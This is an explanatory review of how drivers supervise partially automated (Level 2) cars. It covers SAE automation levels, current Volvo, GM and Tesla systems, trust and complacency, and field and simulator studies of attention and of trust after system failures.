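# How exposure to system failures shapes drivers' supervision of partially automated driving

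## Partially automated driving and the driver's task

In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. The software sometimes makes mistakes, and only the driver is there to correct them. Carmakers have sold these systems for more than a decade, at first mainly for motorways and now for city streets as well. How closely drivers watch depends partly on what they expect the car to do. They form those expectations from the failures they experience on the road and from videos, forum posts, news reports and other people.

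### Level 2 and its neighbours

The standards body SAE International classifies driving automation in its standard J3016, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. Cruise control that manages only speed and distance is Level 1. Partial automation, which controls steering and speed together, is Level 2. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is still driving while a Level 2 feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise it constantly.

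At Level 3, the person may stop watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the complete driving task to the system from this level upwards, and the person has to drive only when prompted. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "traffic jam chauffeur" and notes that a Level 3 feature might hand back control at work zones and exits. A Level 4 feature drives under limited conditions and, according to SAE International (2022), will not require anyone to take over. A driverless taxi confined to one district would be one example.

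The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for the driver, and SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) called it a key distinction. A Level 3 car is designed to let the driver read a newspaper, but doing so in a Level 2 car leaves it unsupervised. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that too much trust is a serious safety problem at the lower levels. At the higher levels, they expect the main problem to be people trusting the car too little to use it, which they consider less serious.

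### Systems on sale in late 2026

Level 2 systems differ considerably in what they require of the driver's hands. Volvo's Pilot Assist holds the car's speed and keeps it centred in the lane while the driver keeps a hand on the wheel at all times, according to TractionLife's *2027 Volvo EX60 First Drive Review*. Sensors in the wheel check for the hand, though the owner's manual page *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations* notes that gloves can interfere with them. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, judged the hand sensing in Volvo's small EX30 not to be robust and found that the car does not lock drivers out of the system after repeated warnings.

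General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads GM has mapped. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the system alerts drivers who seem distracted. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 equipped vehicles in August 2026, and InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe* dates the European launch to mid-December. Super Cruise remains a Level 2 system there too. GM plans a version for 2028 that would also let drivers look away from the road. A GM executive quoted in Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026) spoke of taking a meeting or watching a movie on the way, which drivers should not do with the current Super Cruise.

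Tesla changed its range of systems more than the other two companies did in 2026. Its basic system, Autopilot, combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which reads the lane markings and keeps the car between them, as Jacobs explains in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*. Tesla stopped supplying Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada on 23 January 2026, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). Those cars now come with only the cruise control, and buyers who want automated steering must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. California's motor vehicle department found in December 2025 that Tesla had used both names misleadingly in its marketing, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla dropped the word "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing and then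 sued the department. Autopilot still matters for the evidence because several field studies of drivers' attention used cars that had it.

FSD (Supervised), which came out of a long public beta programme, also works on city streets, where it changes lanes, follows a route and handles traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November 2026, and the driver must still watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). In early December, Elon Musk said the system had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Italy was the twelfth EU country to approve it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026).

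A cabin camera follows the driver's face and eyes. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 makes this attention monitoring work more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, but less strict in the driver profiles for higher speeds.

Tesla's Robotaxi service, which is separate from FSD in customers' own cars, runs in parts of six American metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Robotaxi has a safety driver. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), customers' cars might join the service without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its zones. Until then, FSD owners must supervise their cars, just as Volvo owners must.

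### What supervision consists of

The driver's task has four steps. The driver looks at the road, recognises that the system is about to make an error, decides whether and how to intervene, and steers or brakes. The driver has to complete all four in the time that the driving situation allows.

At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres a second, so without slowing down it would reach an obstacle 50 metres ahead in about six seconds. That is plenty of time for a driver who is already looking at the road. During a two-second glance at the centre screen the car travels 17 metres, which leaves four seconds and is still workable. At 100 km/h the car covers almost 28 metres a second and would hit the obstacle after 1.8 seconds, before the glance ended. Under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. A driver who brakes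 50 metres from the obstacle at 100 km/h therefore cannot stop in time and has to steer around it.

The recognition step has no real equivalent in ordinary driving, because people who drive themselves know whether they are about to brake. A driver supervising the system sees the obstacle but has to guess whether the car will respond, and for a while a car that will brake late feels the same as one that will not brake at all. Suppose that a system normally starts to slow 25 metres before an obstacle. A driver at 30 km/h who waits until that point to see whether the car slows has three seconds left before reaching the obstacle, despite having watched the whole time. Braking sooner is safer, but then the driver never finds out whether the system would have braked in time.

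How much of this work falls to the driver depends on whether the car gives a warning. At an announced limit, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and hands back control with a takeover request, usually a mix of sounds, lights and messages that alerts the driver to the problem. In a silent failure, the system stays on and handles the situation wrongly without warning, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

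Level 2 drivers have to expect failures both with and without a warning. Volvo's *Pilot Assist limitations*, from an older manual, warns that the system may have trouble helping properly or may switch itself off where markings are worn or lanes split. GM's GMC brand tells Super Cruise drivers to be ready to take control "even in the absence of prompts". Digital Trends (2026) reports a driver's claim that FSD did not slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, that was a silent failure.

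Level 3 automation relies on alerting the driver when it reaches its limits, so researchers can study it by issuing a takeover request and timing the response. The results do not apply well to Level 2, because a driver who responds promptly to a request might not have noticed the same problem without one.

### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Much of the research on partially automated cars concerns trust. Walker and colleagues start from Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance and monitoring, by contrast, are behaviours. A driver relies on the system by leaving it on and letting it steer through bends. Monitoring concerns where the driver looks and for how long.

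Trust, reliance and monitoring often change together. In an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues (2016), which Walker and colleagues cite, the trust that people reported was strongly related to how often they checked on the automation. But that relationship does not establish that a change in trust will change where a given driver looks. Walker and colleagues stress that trust can lead to reliance but does not determine it, since workload and time pressure also play a part. Someone may trust the car less after watching a crash video and still pick up the phone the next morning when a message arrives. An alarm from the cabin camera may bring a driver's eyes back to the road without changing their opinion of the car. Another driver may rely on the system less after a scare, switching it off more often, but watch no better when it is on.

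Walker and colleagues propose the term "perceived behavioral control over automation" for the expectation that the system will drive and that the driver can take back control when necessary. Drivers who are confident in their own ability to take over at the last second may look away from the road even when they do not trust the system very much.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver trusts the system in a given situation and how reliable it is there. The definition includes the situation because the same driver can judge a system's reliability accurately on a clear motorway and poorly in roadworks. Calibration is hard to measure because trust is scored on a questionnaire and reliability is counted in failures per thousand kilometres, so researchers cannot compare the two directly. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually assess the match by judgement.

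Drivers rarely know how reliable the system is. Tesla publishes a figure of 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out that no independent auditor has checked it. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes the software and the supervising driver together. To decide how closely to watch, a driver would need to know how often the car would have crashed if nobody had stepped in. Tesla's claim that version 15 improved its "critical intervention rate" 25-fold is closer to that measure, but the company has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline.

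Complacency means watching an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes require. Walker and colleagues, like much of the literature, use the word as a synonym for excessive trust. Keeping it for behaviour is more useful here, because a driver who trusts the car far too much may still watch the road, and one who has a realistic opinion of it may still answer email on the motorway.

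### How researchers measure supervision

Trust cannot be observed directly, so researchers commonly assess it with questionnaires such as the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Because trust changes with experience, Walker and colleagues recommend measuring it repeatedly, before and during use. They also argue that many trust measures are not objective, reliable or valid enough, and may reflect something else, such as comfort or general acceptance of the technology.

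Cameras and eye trackers are the usual tools for measuring how drivers monitor the road. They record the share of time the driver's eyes are off the road and the length of each glance away. A driver who looks away for 20 seconds in a minute has the same share whether they take ten two-second glances or two ten-second ones. At 30 km/h, though, the car travels 83 metres during a ten-second glance, more than the distance to the obstacle in the example above. Neither measure indicates whether the driver understood what they saw, and a driver who is looking at the road, as they must to recognise an error, can still miss it.

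Reaction time is the interval between an event and the driver's response. When the system announces a limit, the interval starts at the takeover request. When the system fails silently, the experimenter has to choose a starting point, such as when the obstacle comes into view or when the car first does something wrong. Reaction times from experiments that choose different starting points are not directly comparable.

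Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if speed and path do not change:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 100 km/h, 50 metres behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 metres a second and would hit the lorry in nine seconds. If the lorry were stationary, the car would hit it in 1.8 seconds. The time to collision when the driver steps in is the margin that remained. A small margin may mean that the driver looked up late, but it can also occur when a driver watched throughout and waited to see whether the car would brake.

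### From exposure to crash

The driver's mental model links a failure to any of these numbers. This model is the driver's picture of what the system can do, where it fails and what failure looks like. According to Walker and colleagues, people form a first model from the media and other people before they ever use the system, then revise it as they drive. Because the revisions depend on which situations drivers happen to encounter, Walker and colleagues would measure experience by the number of different situations rather than by kilometres.

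In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that they had read about but never encountered disappeared from their mental models. The study was small and concerned a Level 1 system. Its results are about beliefs, so they do not show whether these drivers also watched the road less.

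Exposure to a failure can change the driver's mental model and trust, which can change monitoring. Monitoring affects whether and how early the driver intervenes, which helps determine whether the car crashes. Any of these effects may fail to occur. A trust questionnaire after a frightening video tests only the first of these effects, and a crash record documents the outcome but often contains little about what the driver believed or where they were looking.

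## How attention declines when the system rarely fails

On most trips, a partially automated car makes no mistake that the driver has to correct. Drivers who get used to such trips tend to watch less. The three main explanations for this differ on how fast attention should fall and on whether the driver is doing anything wrong.

### Fatigue, complacency and rational sampling

People who watch for rare events get worse at spotting them over time. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance levels off over the next 30 to 90. If the same decline occurs in drivers, they should miss more at the end of a drive than at the beginning, even on their first day with the system and with the phone switched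 off. Trust in the car should make little difference, and a rest should help.

Complacency, by contrast, depends on what else the driver could be doing. A system that has worked well seems to need little watching, so the driver gives more attention to other tasks, such as reading a message or eating. On this account, attention declines over days or weeks without problems, mainly when another task competes for it. A driver with nothing else to do should watch quite well.

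According to the rational sampling account, drivers look at the road as often as seems worthwhile, given how likely a failure is and how bad it would be to miss one. They would therefore look away on an empty, straight motorway and look up before roadworks, regardless of how long they had been driving. A recent failure should make them look more often.

Complacency and rational sampling predict much the same glances, because in both cases drivers look away from the road when the system seems reliable. Looking away is complacent only if the driver misjudges the risk and watches less than it requires. Finding that drivers look at the road less with the system on is therefore not enough to show that they are complacent, since driving may require less watching when the system does part of the work.

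### Missed hazards in simulated drives

The clearest evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from simulators. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. By the end, they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and distressing.

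The same team then tested 60 students in a similar drive, after taking away their phones and watches. The simulated car held its lane at 97 km/h on a straight road in fog. Most of the cars at the junctions had stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and students had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. Detection dropped between the first ten minutes and the second, then stayed roughly level. DeLucia said in Rice Magazine's *attention drivers* that people's known difficulty in monitoring effectively over time extends to monitoring an automated car.

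These students had no access to phones, so texting cannot explain the hazards they missed. But their task differed from supervising a real car. A parked car came into view every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second. A dangerous one appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, far more often than a driver should have to intervene in any production car. Nobody had to steer or brake. Cabrall et al. (2016) had already found little overlap between the well-known vigilance decrement and the tasks that researchers use to study vigilance in driving, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how much a driver would miss on an everyday trip.

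The right remedy depends on why attention declines. In the students' drives, detection was worse when parked cars appeared more often and when the side of the road they appeared on was unpredictable. Greenlee's team took this as evidence of overload, meaning that watching uses up attention faster than the driver can restore it. If so, the driver needs an easier watching task or a break. *Underload on the Road* stresses the opposite risk, that attention fades when a task is too undemanding. A simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, likewise starts from the view that passive monitoring and monotony can cause the decline. In that case, drivers may need more to do.

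Monotony seems to tire people faster when they are not driving. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which well-rested people reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes of automated driving, while those who drove themselves showed almost no signs of fatigue in an hour. Half of the sleep-deprived participants in the automated car were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes.

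Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, report that drivers' vigilance declines more over time with automation than without it. *Mind the road*, a later simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found a much weaker effect in the same direction. Neither time nor driving mode alone significantly affected how quickly people responded to hazards, but the two interacted. Responses slowed slightly over time with partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

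### Steady reliability and a second task

In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

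The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed low or high for the whole session. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed than people with varying reliability. Since some of the people in the constant group had a routine with low reliability, high reliability cannot fully explain the difference. Constancy seems to have mattered too, perhaps because a change every ten minutes gave people a reason to keep checking.

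In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People caught the failures very efficiently, and equally well whether reliability was constant or varied. This result is expected if complacency is the cause, and it counts against a vigilance decrement, because 30 minutes should have been long enough for fatigue to show.

It also seems to contradict Greenlee's results, in which people with nothing else to do missed more and more hazards. The difficulty of the task may account for some of the difference, since it is hard to tell a safely parked car from a dangerous one in a third of a second, hundreds of times. Both mechanisms could operate in a real car, with complacency affecting whether the driver looks up and fatigue affecting what the driver notices after looking.

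Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review covered automation in general, though, and most drivers are less busy than a pilot who also has to manage a fuel gauge. When drivers do take on a second task, it is usually one they choose.

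### Four weeks in a Volvo

Field trials can show what drivers choose to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, ran one with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist as if it were their own (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). Cameras recorded when they disengaged by handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel.

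In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS found little or no difference at first between driving with the system and driving without it, but a large difference a month later. By then, the likelihood that the ten drivers would disengage had more than tripled, and the likelihood that they would have both hands off the wheel was 17 times as high. IIHS originally reported that they had become more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, but corrected its results after finding errors in how analysts had coded the video.

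IIHS presents the figure of 17 as a change since the beginning of the study, but a later analysis that includes the same ten drivers gives an odds ratio of about 17 for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds ratio for the last two weeks compared with the first two is 9.6. The share of time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. The estimate of 17 is also very imprecise because there were so few drivers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 88.

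The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covers 29 drivers from the Boston area in three groups. All of them used the same two 2017 model-year Volvo S90s. Group A drove before Volvo's dealer updated the software in June 2017, group B after that update, and group C after a second one in July 2018. The table shows the percentage of time that drivers spent on visual-manual activity, the researchers' term for eating, grooming, reaching for things, reading, or using a phone or the car's controls. It covers driving at more than 40 km/h on motorways and similar roads.

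| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 / 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 / 7.9 |

The pattern in Groups A and B looks like typical complacency. For two weeks, these drivers engaged less in secondary tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, as if they were monitoring a new system they didn't fully trust. In the next two weeks, they engaged more in secondary tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually.

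That pattern is based on little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist across ten people, so it amounts to about nine minutes of activities such as eating and grooming. Group A's 18.8% amounts to about 11 minutes. Overall visual-manual activity rose with Pilot Assist in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only in group B.

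Group C, for which there is far more data, does not fit the pattern. In the first two weeks, its drivers spent almost a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities, twice the share in their manual driving, and the share stayed at that level. A typical spell lasted 19 seconds in the first period, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than half a kilometre. The researchers coded what drivers did with their hands and counted merely holding a phone, so some of these drivers may have kept their eyes on the road.

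Group C differed from the others in several ways. After the first update, the steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as bends and exits without lane lines, so these drivers had a smoother system than group A. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Training for groups A and B dealt mainly with the system's limits, while the researchers emphasised its benefits to group C. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the analysis, suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have encouraged the early distraction. With nine drivers and so many differences, nobody can tell which one mattered.

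Group C shows that complacency need not take weeks to develop. It may have developed within days, which would not show up in two-week averages, or some drivers may have started the study already expecting the car to cope. Few of them could have got that expectation from similar cars, because only two of the nine had regularly driven one with adaptive cruise control.

Tesla owners changed their behaviour even faster. Morando and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, recorded 16 of them in free-flowing motorway traffic to test whether inattention depends on how long the automation has been running. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, glances downwards and to the centre screen increased above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The vigilance decrement develops over time, so it cannot explain an immediate change. These owners already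 knew their cars, and they seem to have treated switching on Autopilot as permission to look elsewhere.

A related paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analyzed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in uncritical situations. It found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer, and less often related to driving, when the system was on than when it was off.

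All of this evidence comes from older cars. Even the Volvo analysis published in September 2025 uses drives made between November 2016 and May 2019, and *Rinse and repeat* describes its data as a benchmark for a less refined version of the automation. Studies of newer hands-free systems often don't test whether drivers catch silent failures. For example, *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, examines what drivers do when the system switches itself off.

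Newer systems could reduce attention because they give drivers fewer reasons to look up, or improve it because some now have cameras that prompt drivers who look away. In July 2026, IIHS president David Harkey told WTOP News that partial automation can have a safety benefit, but that the institute still worried about risky behaviour and distraction (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026).

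### Evidence that drivers keep watching

The most prominent contrary result comes from another MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019), which examined 18,928 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot. Annotators found a "tricky situation" in 8,729 of them and judged that in every case the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles, so avoidance of the system does not explain the result.

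According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, the data covered 323,384 miles, and drivers reacted in anticipation in 90.6% of the tricky situations. They responded promptly in another 4.5%, and 4.9% fell under "other". The high share of anticipation fits rational sampling, and suggests that these drivers had a fair idea of where Autopilot struggled and took over before it got there.

The sample was hardly typical. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer points out that some participants borrowed cars from MIT after a driving-record check and more training than a buyer would get. Others drove their own Teslas. They had volunteered through channels including owners' forums, and may have wanted to show the car in a good light. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this coloured his view of the work. His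 points about recruitment are still sound, and the researchers also warned that the drivers were unusually keen on technology and included no teenagers.

A bigger problem is that Fridman's team looked only at moments when the driver switched the system off. If a driver was reading a message while the car drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, the lapse does not appear in the data because nobody switched the system off. A lapse that ended in a crash would have been hard to miss, but the data contained no crashes. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers who take over usually do so in time, but much weaker evidence about how often drivers fail to notice that they should take over.

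The Volvo trial measured what drivers did with their hands, and the Tesla study measured when they took over, so both results can be right. A driver may eat breakfast for a third of the journey and still take over before a difficult exit. Fridman and colleagues also suggested that owners may have learned Autopilot's weaknesses from its imperfections and from trying it in unsuitable places. The flight simulation is consistent with this, since people whose automation kept changing in reliability caught more of its failures. Drivers might therefore supervise a more reliable system less well, and a study of Autopilot in 2019 cannot rule that out for later software.

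Other on-road research found that supervising the automation takes effort. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a reaction test indicated a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, and the foundation suggests that the drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings. Reagan and colleagues cite similar work by McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in which drivers new to partial automation had about the same workload with and without it, but a higher workload with it after six weeks with the car. These results are hard to reconcile with a general decline in attention. On the simpler of the motorways, though, workload with the automation fell between the first test and the second. A reaction test also cannot show whether drivers put their effort into watching the road or into something else.

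### How much watching is enough

Whether a glance away is reasonable depends on how often the system fails and how much time a failure leaves. A simple model shows how. Suppose a driver looks up for an instant, looks away for *T* seconds, and keeps repeating this. A silent failure begins at a random moment, and the driver has to notice it within *m* seconds to react in time. For look-aways longer than *m*,

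share of failures noticed too late = (*T* − *m*) ÷ *T*

With four seconds available, a driver who looks away for ten seconds at a time will be late for 60% of failures. A driver who looks away for five seconds at a time will be late for 20%, and one who never looks away for more than four seconds will never be late. Real drivers vary their glances and can miss things in plain sight, so they will be late more often than these figures suggest.

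Suppose the ten-second driver makes ten trips a week in a car that fails on one trip in 100. That driver will notice a failure too late about once every 17 weeks, so the habit is reckless on a motorway. If the car fails on one trip in 10,000, the driver will be late about once every 32 years. Some drivers would accept that risk, particularly if most failures were harmless, but other road users might not, since a million drivers with the same habit would still be late about 31,000 times a year.

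So the same behaviour can be complacent in one car and arguably sensible in another, and the driver has to guess which car they are in. Their main evidence is a run of trips on which nothing went wrong. Statisticians have a shortcut for such runs, the rule of three. If the system fails on a proportion *p* of trips, the chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the clean run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

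(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trips without a failure, or 30 weeks of commuting, a driver still cannot rule out a failure rate of one trip in 100, the rate at which ten-second glances were reckless. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such trips, or about 58 years at ten a week. The typical participant in the Volvo trial made 21 trips on the roads that the researchers analysed. Even if Pilot Assist had been on for every trip and had never erred, that participant could have ruled out only failure rates above about one trip in seven.

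In the Tesla study, none of the 8,729 tricky situations involved a late response, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one late response in 2,900 situations. This low bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. The true uncertainty is also larger, because the rule assumes independent cases and many of the situations came from the same drivers.

The same conditions limit what a commuter can conclude. The rule applies only if the failure rate stays constant, so a long record on one dry motorway is weak evidence about a wet one, and a software update may make the old record irrelevant. A trip also counts as clean only if the driver would have noticed a failure. Someone who looks at a phone for a third of the journey will miss some errors that happen to cause no harm, and will wrongly count those trips as clean.

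Early experience is especially misleading. If the system fails on one trip in 100, about 37% of drivers will have no failures in their first 100 trips.

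## What drivers do after the system fails in front of them

A driver who has seen the system fail knows that it can, and perhaps also where and how. On the rational sampling account, drivers should look at the road more often after a recent failure. Few experiments test this prediction directly, because most measure how much drivers say they trust the car after a failure, not whether they watch the road more.

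### How trust falls and recovers

Long before carmakers sold Level 2 systems, psychologists had described how trust in automation usually changes. In Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated industrial plant with automatic controls. Their trust grew as they used the plant, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered as the plant ran without further faults.

In two simulator studies at Ulm University, drivers' trust in a Level 3 car on a motorway fell after a malfunction and then recovered. In the first study, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust a dozen times during the session. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway through the drive. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group's average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, then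 returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the last manoeuvre, they trusted the car about as much as the people who had no malfunction.

Trust similarly dipped briefly and then recovered after a takeover request early in the drive. After another request near the end, trust fell in both groups and was still lower once the car had resumed driving. The session ended there, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered again.

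The malfunction was mild, since the car stopped itself and no participant had to notice the problem unaided. The Ulm researchers also measured only trust. Their participants could play Tetris while the car drove, so a Level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car throughout, might react quite differently.

The second Ulm study, with 47 people, tested whether preparing drivers for a malfunction reduces the trust they lose when one occurs. Before the drive, some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned later, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, while that of unprepared participants fell from 5.6 to 5.1. Because the prepared group received both the explanation and the practice malfunction, the study cannot separate the effects of the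 two. It also does not show whether prepared participants would have watched the car less closely than the others.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) also measured only trust, but it simulated a Level 2 car, which is closer to what drivers can buy. The 56 participants took four motorway drives. In the third, the system gave five seconds' notice in a bend and then switched itself off, either because of sudden fog or because of a malfunction. Average trust dropped slightly afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant. After a fourth drive without a failure, trust rose significantly, from about 62 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Individual responses varied a lot, and only 32 of the 56 drivers lost trust after the third drive and regained it after the fourth.

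Whether researchers find a dip in trust can depend on when they ask drivers about it. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, point out that ratings taken only before and after an experiment cannot show how trust changes in between. Some earlier experiments found no change in trust after a takeover request, but they let people keep driving before asking them again, so trust may have dipped and recovered by then.

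### Trust after a warning and after a crash

The experiment behind Mishler and Chen's paper, reported in Mishler's *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (2019), included an emergency. Mishler gave 122 students seven short simulated drives in a single session. The car, which Mishler places between Level 2 and Level 3, avoided obstacles and could request a takeover, but the students had to watch for errors with their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals.

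The first three drives went smoothly, and trust rose. In the fourth, roadworks blocked the lane. For some students, the car changed lanes without help. For others, it beeped about six seconds before it would have hit the roadworks, to make them take over. For a third group, it kept driving towards the roadworks without warning.

Of the 42 students who heard the warning, 41 avoided a crash, compared with 16 of the 42 who had the silent failure. These students had driven for about 20 minutes, and Mishler had told them to concentrate on the road and be ready for a takeover request. Among those who avoided a crash, the average reaction time was 3.2 seconds with the warning and 4.1 seconds without it. This comparison understates the difference because it leaves out the 26 students in the silent-failure group who reacted too late. When Mishler assigned everyone who crashed the maximum time of 5.8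 seconds, the averages were 3.3 seconds with the warning and 5.2 seconds without it.

The trust ratings barely reflect this difference. Trust fell in both groups, and it was not significantly lower among the students who had experienced the silent failure than among those who had heard the warning. Mishler suggests that drivers may mistake an unexplained takeover request for a failure. If so, a drop in trust is a poor sign of better calibration, because a car that drives into roadworks without warning needs much closer watching than one that works as intended and warns its driver in time when it reaches a limit.

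Over the last three drives, trust slowly rose again in both groups but did not reach its earlier level. None of these drives contained another emergency, and Mishler did not record where the students looked. The trust ratings do not show whether someone who had crashed in the fourth drive watched the road throughout the fifth or relaxed after a minute.

Trust may affect how quickly drivers respond. Kamaraj et al. cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), who raised some drivers' trust in the system and lowered that of others. In a safety-critical situation, the drivers with raised trust took longer to respond. If a failure lowers trust, it might therefore speed up the next response, at least until trust recovers. But Körber's team did not lower trust by letting the car fail, so it is uncertain whether a failure would have the same effect.

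### Failures at the start of a drive

A failure may do more lasting damage to trust if it happens before the driver has seen the system work. *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* (Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 61 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car. During a 35-minute motorway drive, the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres and the car zigzagged up to 1.2 metres sideways. This happened to some drivers one minute into the drive and to the others near the end.

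Trust dropped at the zigzag in both groups. Among drivers who experienced it late, trust had been rising over the preceding half hour. Among those who experienced it early, trust had risen again by the next rating, six minutes later, but then stopped rising, even though the car later handled roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer. Manchon and colleagues contrast this with the Ulm result, where trust recovered fully after a malfunction in the middle of the drive. They suggest that drivers forgive a failure more easily once they have seen the system perform well.

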